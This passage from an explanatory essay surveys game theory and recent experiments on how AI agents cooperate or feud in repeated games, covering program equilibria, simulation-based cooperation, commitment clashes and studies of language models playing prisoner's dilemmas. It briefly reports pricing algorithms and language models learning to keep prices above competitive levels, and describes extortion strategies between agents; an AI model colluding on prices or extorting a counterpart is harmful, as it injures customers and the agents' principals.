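3. Defectors then spread and can take over the population.

Permanent defection can collapse in a similar way. Suppose some players in a population of defectors start by defecting and then copy their partner's last move. They never see anyone cooperate, so they behave like everyone else and their share of the population also drifts. Once it passes about 7%, an ordinary tit-for-tat player does better than the residents. Its first cooperative move gets these copiers to cooperate in every other round, so it earns about 24 against them, while defectors earn 10 against each other.

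Cooperation is vulnerable because nobody tests the threats that protect it, so players who would never punish become common. An agent that has cooperated for a thousand rounds might likewise lose its readiness to retaliate without anybody noticing. Willingness to cooperate can also spread unnoticed, which makes defection vulnerable too.

These models apply only loosely to two permanent rivals, because there is no population in which one can replace the other. But if developers update their agents and keep the changes that work, the agents' strategies may drift, and neither cooperation nor a feud would have to be permanent.

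### Finding an equilibrium

An agent can follow an equilibrium strategy only if it can find one. This can be extremely hard with three or more players, even though the folk theorem describes how to build an equilibrium from an agreed outcome and a threat. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2008) proved in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* that no fast method finds an approximate Nash equilibrium in all infinitely repeated games with three players, unless a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard also has fast solutions. This is true even when every payoff in the stage game is −1, 0 or 1.

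The proof shows that a repeated game with one extra player is as hard to solve as a single-round game without that player. A three-player repeated game can therefore be as hard as a two-player single-round game, which earlier work had shown to be hard. The proof does not show that two-player repeated games are hard, because it compares them with single-round games for one player, who only has to pick the best option.

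Two players also avoid the problem because each can quickly find the harshest punishment for its only rival. An agent can treat this task as a zero-sum game in which it tries to minimise the rival's payoff, and standard methods solve such games quickly. Patient agents can then use those punishments to enforce any outcome that the folk theorem allows. With three players, two of them have to coordinate their punishment of the third while randomising separately, which is much harder to calculate.

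The theorem concerns worst cases, so not every game with three agents is difficult. In a prisoner's dilemma with any number of players, for example, mutual defection is an obvious equilibrium. Borgs and colleagues also conclude that no efficient learning method can be generally self-enforcing with three or more players, because an agent whose opponents all use the method may do better by using a different one. Two agents have the opposite problem because they can easily compute far more equilibria than they need.

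### Agents that read each other's code

Software agents might choose between equilibria in ways that people can't. In a *program game*, each player submits a program that reads the other programs' source code and then chooses an action. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the equilibrium concept for these games in 2004. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they cooperate even in a single-round game, and neither gains by changing their program because the other's program would then defect.

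This removes the need for patience, but multiple equilibria remain. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that Tennenholtz proved his own folk theorem. Players can reach any payoffs that are feasible through independent choices and give each player at least its minmax payoff.

In the running example, two agents could each submit a program that checks whether its opponent's code is identical to its own. If it is, the program attacks with probability 0.7 and defects otherwise. If it isn't, the program always attacks. Each agent averages 1 − 4 × 0.7 = −1.8. An agent that submits anything else faces certain attack and gets at most −2, so neither gains by changing its program. Each will therefore probably attack the other, even though they meet only once and fully understand each other's programs.

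Checking for identical code also makes cooperation fragile. If two developers write the same cooperative program with slightly different wording, the two versions defect against each other. An alternative program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. This tolerates differences in wording, but Cooper and colleagues point out that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be impossible.

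Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more practical program in 2019. With a small probability ε, it cooperates. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies the simulated opponent's move. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain, which eventually ends because each link has probability ε of cooperating without simulating further. At ε = 0.1, the chain contains nine simulations on average.

Against this program, an agent that always defects gets 5 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.4. A defector gets the same average against grim trigger at δ = 0.9. No program gains by departing from cooperation if ε is at most 1/3. This corresponds to tit-for-tat's requirement that δ be at least 2/3, because the program in effect plays tit-for-tat against its opponent's simulated past.

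With three players, the number of simulations in Oesterheld's method can grow without end, because each program may simulate two others, which each simulate two more. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go, and they obtain a folk theorem for these programs too. They also prove that without shared random numbers, no method based on simulation can reach every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. The programs that share random numbers finish with probability 1, but their expected running time is infinite when ε is small, unless they are modified.

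### Agents that watch themselves being simulated

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers two agents that watch a simulation of their own encounter before they act. A single simulation does not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The simulated agents have no simulation to watch, so the real agents know they are real and defect whatever they saw in the simulation.

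The result is different if the simulated agents can also watch a simulation, whose agents can watch another, and so on. The device refuses each request for a further simulation with, say, 1% probability, so that the chain eventually ends. An agent that has watched 30 nested simulations cannot tell whether it is real or is itself simulated and being watched by another pair of agents. If it is simulated, defecting gains it nothing, because only the real agents' actions count, and it may lead the agents watching to defect.

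Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, and a 1% chance of refusal corresponds to a δ of 0.99. Grim trigger then works as usual, with an agent cooperating unless one of the simulations it has watched contains a defection.

But every other equilibrium of the repeated game carries over too. In the alternating feud, the agents would attack after watching an even number of simulations and defect after watching an odd number. The real agents would attack each other slightly more than half the time, for an expected payoff of about −1.01 each, even though they meet only once.

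Kovarik and colleagues warn that grim trigger can support extortion. One agent could defect whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten and still demand that the other cooperate. In the running example, the victim would expect a payoff of about 2.7 and the extorter 3.2. The victim accepts because refusing would lead to mutual defection.

Code reading and simulation are most useful to agents that meet only once or are otherwise too impatient to cooperate. Two permanent rivals with a high δ can already sustain the equilibria these methods make possible. They might gain more from using the methods to verify what the other did or intends to do, but each would have to be sure that the code it inspected was the code its rival was running. An agent that fears attack also has good reason not to let its rival search its code for weaknesses.

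### Demands that clash

Even advanced agents may not solve the selection problem, according to Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems. The ability to make binding commitments and disclose private information removes some causes of war, but it does not guarantee that agents who each want a peaceful settlement will choose the same one.

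His main example is incompatible commitments. An agent may commit to accepting only certain settlements and to punishing its counterpart otherwise. If it must commit before it knows the other's commitment, their demands may clash.

In the running example, suppose each agent can either accept any peaceful plan or insist on one that gives it 4 per round. To average 4, it must defect in half of the rounds while the other agent always cooperates, which leaves the other with 1.5. If both insist, they feud and each gets −1.

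| | Other is flexible | Other insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Flexible** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 4 |
| **Insist** | 4, 1.5 | −1, −1 |

An agent that insists gains 1 against a flexible rival and loses 2.5 against one that also insists, so insisting is the better choice when the agent is more than about 71% sure its rival is flexible. If both agents are that sure, both insist and end up in a feud that neither expected, even though each reasoned correctly from its mistaken belief about the other.

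If an agent could see its rival's commitment before making its own, it would give way to a rival that had committed to insisting on its demand. But that gives both agents a reason to commit first, perhaps before they have thought carefully about what to demand. Better commitment technology could make this problem worse.

Clifton suggests that agents could add fallback rules to their commitments. If the agents above agreed in advance to return to equal cooperation whenever their demands clashed, each could insist on its demand and still get 3. But an agent might also insist on a fallback that favours itself, and the agents would then need another rule for clashes between fallbacks. Layers of fallback rules can reduce the risk, but only if the agents' rules are compatible at some level.

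Clifton thinks a different failure is unlikely, in which rational agents correctly predict each other's behaviour but still settle on an equilibrium that is bad for both. The human experiments give some reason to doubt this, since many participants failed to reach cooperation even when it was both efficient and risk dominant. But most of them could not talk to their partners, whereas AI agents probably could. The clash of demands is a more plausible cause of a feud, because it requires only that each agent overestimate its rival's willingness to give way. The feud could then outlast the demands that started it.

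## How current AI models behave in repeated games

Two agents starting a permanent relationship have no shared history, so their first moves depend on the habits they bring to it. A language model's habits come from its training and instructions. Researchers have begun to measure these habits by having models play repeated games for points.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six AI models play four games in every combination. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, only one of which reasons before answering. Each model was instructed to maximise its own points. In the repeated version, the models knew that each round had an 80% chance of leading to another (δ = 0.8), and they saw the moves from the last three rounds.

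One game was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The others were:

- **Traveller's dilemma:** two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that many points. Otherwise both get the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other.
- **Public goods game:** three players each keep a point or put it in a pot, which grows by half and is then split equally.
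- **Trust game:** one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides at the same moment whether to share the returns.

Tewolde and colleagues scaled all scores so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The models averaged 0.07 in a single round and 0.59 when they played the same rival repeatedly.

The models did much worse when they met a new partner each round. Their average was 0.32 if they could see the partner's recent moves, and 0.23 if they could also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. The chance of another round was still 80%, so the difference came from changing partners. This is good evidence that a relationship neither side can leave makes current models more cooperative.

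### Which games the models find hard

The average score is 0.59, but scores differ widely between the games. The table compares them with two measures from earlier sections, both calculated from each game's payoffs. The first is the lowest δ at which grim trigger sustains cooperation. The second is how likely each rival must be to play grim trigger, rather than always defect, for cooperating to be worthwhile.

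| | Lowest δ for grim trigger | Chance of grim trigger needed at δ = 0.8 | Score in single rounds | Score when repeated | Score when repeated, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust game** | 0.63 | 13% | 0.09 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 0.50 | 25% | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| **Traveller's dilemma** | 0.25 | 13% | 0.06 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| **Public goods game** | 0.50 | 50% | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.99 |

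The lowest δ poorly predicts how the models played. They did best in the trust game, which requires the most patience, and badly in the traveller's dilemma, which requires the least. The required chance of grim trigger is a better predictor, because it correctly ranks the trust game first, the public goods game last and the prisoner's dilemma in between.

Compared with permanent defection, cooperating should be nearly as safe in the traveller's dilemma as in the trust game. But GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the traveller's dilemma, as they did in the public goods game. One reason may be that a player in the traveller's dilemma can undercut its rival by a single point, an option that the comparison with permanent defection ignores.

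The last column comes from a simulation of selection. Each model starts with an equal share of a population, and over 1,000 steps higher-scoring models gain share from lower-scoring ones. The average score rises to 0.99. In single rounds, the average falls from 0.07 to 0.02 because selection favours the models that exploit cooperators.

Selection changes which models are present, but not how any of them plays. The final population cooperates because the remaining models do well with each other. Two permanent rivals are not part of such a population, but if developers replace agents that perform poorly, these results suggest that the developers' choices would favour cooperation as long as the relationship lasts.

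Outside enforcement raised the models' scores more than repetition did. The models averaged 0.70 when they could hand their decisions to a neutral mediator and 0.80 when they could sign binding contracts to pay each other for particular moves. Two agents with no authority above them could not use such contracts.

### Whether patience matters to the models

If the models weighed up future payoffs, they should cooperate more when another round is more likely. Tewolde and colleagues tested this in the prisoner's dilemma by changing the continuation probability:

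| Chance of another round | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of grim trigger that makes cooperating worthwhile** | 43% | 25% | 11% |
| **Average score with the same rival** | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| **Average score with changing partners** | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

With the same rival, the score shows no upward trend as the chance of another round rises, although the case for cooperating becomes much stronger. With changing partners, where the models saw only each partner's own record, the score fell as that chance rose, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Experienced human players, by contrast, cooperate more when another round is more likely.

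Other researchers have found the same insensitivity to the continuation probability. Akata and colleagues (2025) found it in GPT-4, and Tewolde and colleagues note that their own result agrees with work by Pal and colleagues (2026) on five language models.

These results don't refute the theory's thresholds, however, because all three settings were above both of them. With these payoffs, cooperation is an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.5 and risk dominant when δ is above about 0.67. A sharper test would set the chance of another round at 30% (δ = 0.3), where no threat available in the game could sustain full cooperation. If models still cooperated there, they would not be calculating in the way the theory assumes.

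The models almost always defected in single rounds but usually cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so they do distinguish between having a future and having none. They may respond only to whether the game will continue, and not to how much future rounds are worth. If so, careful calculations of δ for agents that play monthly or hourly would be of little use in predicting how these models behave, and it would matter more whether an agent's instructions mention that the relationship will continue.

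The models' written reasoning is consistent with self-interest. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons the models gave for their moves, and the most common were maximising their own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy. But a model can give a strategic reason for a move without calculating whether that reason holds at the stated δ.

### Whether learning leads to equilibrium

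An agent that starts with poor habits might still learn from experience, and a permanent relationship gives it plenty of time. Economists studied this possibility in pricing software before language models became common. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that simple pricing algorithms could learn to punish a rival's price cut and then return to high prices. Later work has found that language models can also set prices above the competitive level, although the result depends on how their instructions are worded and whether they can communicate.

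Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, asked whether AI agents that learn about each other must eventually reach a Nash equilibrium. Each agent in his model has a list of strategies that its rival might be following, with a probability for each, and repeats three steps:

1. Update the probabilities using the rival's latest move.
2. Draw one strategy from the list at random, according to those probabilities.
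3. Play the best reply to that strategy, taking future rounds into account.

Acting on one random guess is usually worse than weighing all the possibilities, but Kang proves a limit on the loss. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the loss in average payoff is at most the chance that two independent draws from the list differ. If an agent gives one strategy a 90% chance and another 10%, the limit is 0.18. At 99% and 1%, it is 0.02. The randomness therefore matters less as the agent learns.

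Kang shows that, under certain assumptions, such agents eventually play almost as they would in some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. The result puts no limit on how many rounds this takes, which is acceptable for agents that never leave but makes it less useful for predicting their first hundred rounds.

The most demanding assumption is that the agent eventually learns its rival's strategy from play, or narrows it down to alternatives that make no difference to its own choices. Suppose an agent believes there is a 90% chance that its rival plays grim trigger and a 10% chance that it cooperates unconditionally. As long as both agents cooperate, the two strategies produce the same moves, so the probabilities never change. But the best replies to them differ, because an unconditional cooperator never punishes defection.

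In each round the agent therefore has a 10% chance of guessing wrong and defecting, and it is more likely than not to do so within seven rounds. If its rival really plays grim trigger, the two would then reach a Nash equilibrium, but one of permanent mutual defection. Kang avoids this problem in his simulations by giving the agents lists on which the rival's moves eventually rule out every wrong guess.

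Kang's simulations used Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, playing against copies of itself in five games that ranged from the prisoner's dilemma to a contest over marketing promotions. The model played unaided, by predicting the rival's next move and replying to it, or by following the full procedure. He reports that the results confirmed his theory. An agent that looks only one move ahead can find an equilibrium of a single round, but generally cannot sustain outcomes that depend on later rewards.

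In the running example, an agent that looks only one move ahead would always defect, so it could not sustain cooperation, but it would also never join a feud.

Kang's theorem gives no reason to expect cooperation rather than a feud. If both agents start nearly certain that the other will follow the rules of the alternating feud, both attack in the first round and defect in the second. Each sees what it expected and becomes more certain, so learning can make play stable and predictable but no less destructive.

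The model also has help from a program in the simulations. The model picks its guess about the rival from a fixed list, and the program then tests possible replies by simulating how the game would continue. The experiment therefore shows what a model can do inside a well-designed program, which may differ from what a deployed agent would do unaided.

### People playing against a chatbot

A model's strategies are easier to see against an opponent less predictable than another model. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 126 people each play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2, with an 80% chance of another round. They copied the design of Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in which people played each other, so that they could compare the results. Some participants could chat with the model before every round, and others only before the first round of each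 game.

The payoffs were 37 for defecting alone, 30 for mutual cooperation, 17 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Cooperation is an equilibrium at any δ of at least 0.35, and at 0.8 it is worthwhile if the chance of grim trigger is above about 27%. (Anwar and Georgalos give 40%, because they measure the lone cooperator's loss from the payoff of mutual cooperation instead of mutual defection.)

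The share of moves that were cooperative was:

| | First three games | Last three games | All seven games |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Against the chatbot, chat before the first round** | 79% | 83% | 81% |
| **Against a person, chat before the first round** | 60% | 94% | 77% |
| **Against the chatbot, chat before every round** | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| **Against a person, chat before every round** | 74% | 99% | 87% |

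People cooperated with the chatbot at a high rate from the start, but the rate hardly rose with experience. Pairs of people cooperated less at first but ended close to full cooperation.

Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies people used. When players chatted before the first round, 49% of those facing the chatbot played grim trigger in the last three games, while 55% of those facing a person played the more forgiving tit-for-tat. When they chatted before every round, 71% of those facing a person cooperated unconditionally, while no strategy accounted for more than about 22% of those facing the chatbot.

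People also committed to cooperate more often when writing to the chatbot, in 26 to 30% of their messages, compared with 5 to 9% of messages between people. Threats were extremely rare in both cases. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people cooperate with AI but rely on the threat of punishment rather than on trust.

That conclusion is tentative because the two sets of games came from different experiments with different participants, and the chat periods were longer with the chatbot. People playing each other also learned alongside their partners, whereas the chatbot started every game afresh. If the mistrust is real, it matters for permanent rivals because grim trigger works badly when moves are misreported.

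The chatbot cooperated conditionally. With chat before the first round only, its moves across all seven games best fitted a mixture of tit-for-tat (47%) and grim trigger (43%). With chat before every round, they best fitted a mixture of tit-for-tat (66%) and unconditional cooperation (23%), with no grim trigger. The estimated share of permanent defection was zero in both cases. Chatting before every round may therefore have made the chatbot more forgiving, which would help two communicating agents end a punishment.

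These estimates are fragile, however. In the last three games with chat before the first round, the estimated share of grim trigger fell from 43% to 10%. The model had no memory of earlier games, so it could not have learned from them, and only its opponents had changed. When opponents rarely defect, there is little evidence to distinguish a forgiving strategy from an unforgiving one.

### When formatting matters more than the game

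In theory, an agent's choice between cooperation and defection depends on the payoffs, δ and what it expects its rival to do. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that the choice can also depend on the layout of the instructions. They had models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the running example (5, 3, 1 and 0). Every version of the instructions described the agent as strategic and eager to maximise its payoff, and the versions differed only in whether the description was a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table.

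When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, those with the bulleted list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those with the paragraph. The size of this effect varied greatly between models:

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gap in cooperation caused by format** | 76 points | about 77 points | about 36 points | about 1 point |

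GPT-5.2 was just as inconsistent against a simple program that always cooperated. It earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph. Against this program, defecting earns 5 points per round and was the only correct choice given the model's own stated goal, while cooperating earns 3. Since 2 points is the largest gap possible, the model must have defected in practically every round with the table and cooperated in practically every round with the paragraph.

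Moral wording also increased cooperation, while changing how past rounds were shown to the model had only small effects. Ye and colleagues present these results as a warning to researchers who use models to simulate human societies. The results apply more directly to AI agents, because a deployed agent also receives its instructions in a particular format. Two developers with the same model and goals could unintentionally produce one agent that cooperates and one that defects because they format their instructions differently.

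Faults in the game software can also produce false results. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) corrects the first version of the same study after a check against the raw transcripts. Seven models had played 400 prisoner's dilemmas of 15 rounds each, in which they could exchange promises. A limit on answer length cut off models that reasoned at length, and the software recorded every empty answer as a defection. This happened in 1,498 of the 1,920 moves by one model, Kimi K2.

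Cooperation declined to 76% in the uncorrected record, but most of that decline was a recording error. Among genuine answers, cooperation began at about 95% and was still about 90% in the last five rounds. The error also accidentally created a version of the monitoring problem for Kimi K2's opponents, because Kimi K2 appeared to defect when it had not chosen any move.

The first version's second flaw was that it compared the models with players who know that round 15 is the last and should therefore defect throughout. The models saw only the number of the current round and nothing about when the game would end, so cooperating in round 15 could be good strategy. Pechon-Elkins and Chun now report the cooperation rate without comparing it to any equilibrium.

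### From fifteen rounds to a permanent rivalry

Results from the prisoner's dilemma may overstate how well models cooperate in less familiar games. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models handled it so well partly because it is one of the most discussed games. They left out the game's name and gave the moves neutral labels, but a model could still recognise the payoffs. Anwar and Georgalos similarly suspect that GPT-5.2 favours tit-for-tat because the strategy is prominent in its training data. Two agents that compete for computing power or customers may not recognise their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, and the models' weaker results in the traveller's dilemma are a reason to expect less cooperation in such cases.

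The games were also short. Tewolde and colleagues used games of 15 rounds in which later rounds counted for less. The first five rounds made up more than two thirds of each score, so the scores mainly measure how a relationship begins. If a log misreports 1% of cooperative moves, two cooperating agents have a 74% chance of completing 15 rounds without a false report. Most games of this length would therefore end without testing whether the agents can recover from one, while permanent rivals would face that test repeatedly.

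The experiments provide even less evidence about feuds. Except in Chupilkin's game, where one attack ended play, the worst thing players could do to each other was defect, which is also the best move in a single round. A model that defects for ten rounds may be punishing its rival or just protecting itself. Researchers could distinguish these motives only if a model could choose an attack that also lowered its own score.

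The limited evidence on forgiveness is mixed. Fontana and colleagues (2025) found that earlier models were more forgiving than people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended not to forgive even a single defection. In the version of *CoopEval* with changing partners, models defected 80 to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. However, retaliating once is very different from retaliating for a thousand rounds, and a model that sees only the last three rounds cannot keep retaliating for an older defection.

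Researchers could learn more by starting two agents in the middle of a feud, giving them an imperfect log and an attack that lowers payoffs, and letting them play for hundreds of rounds. If the attacks stopped, the researchers could vary whether the agents can talk, how much of the past they remember and how their instructions describe the rival. This would test whether agents can leave a bad equilibrium, which is a different skill from avoiding one at the start.
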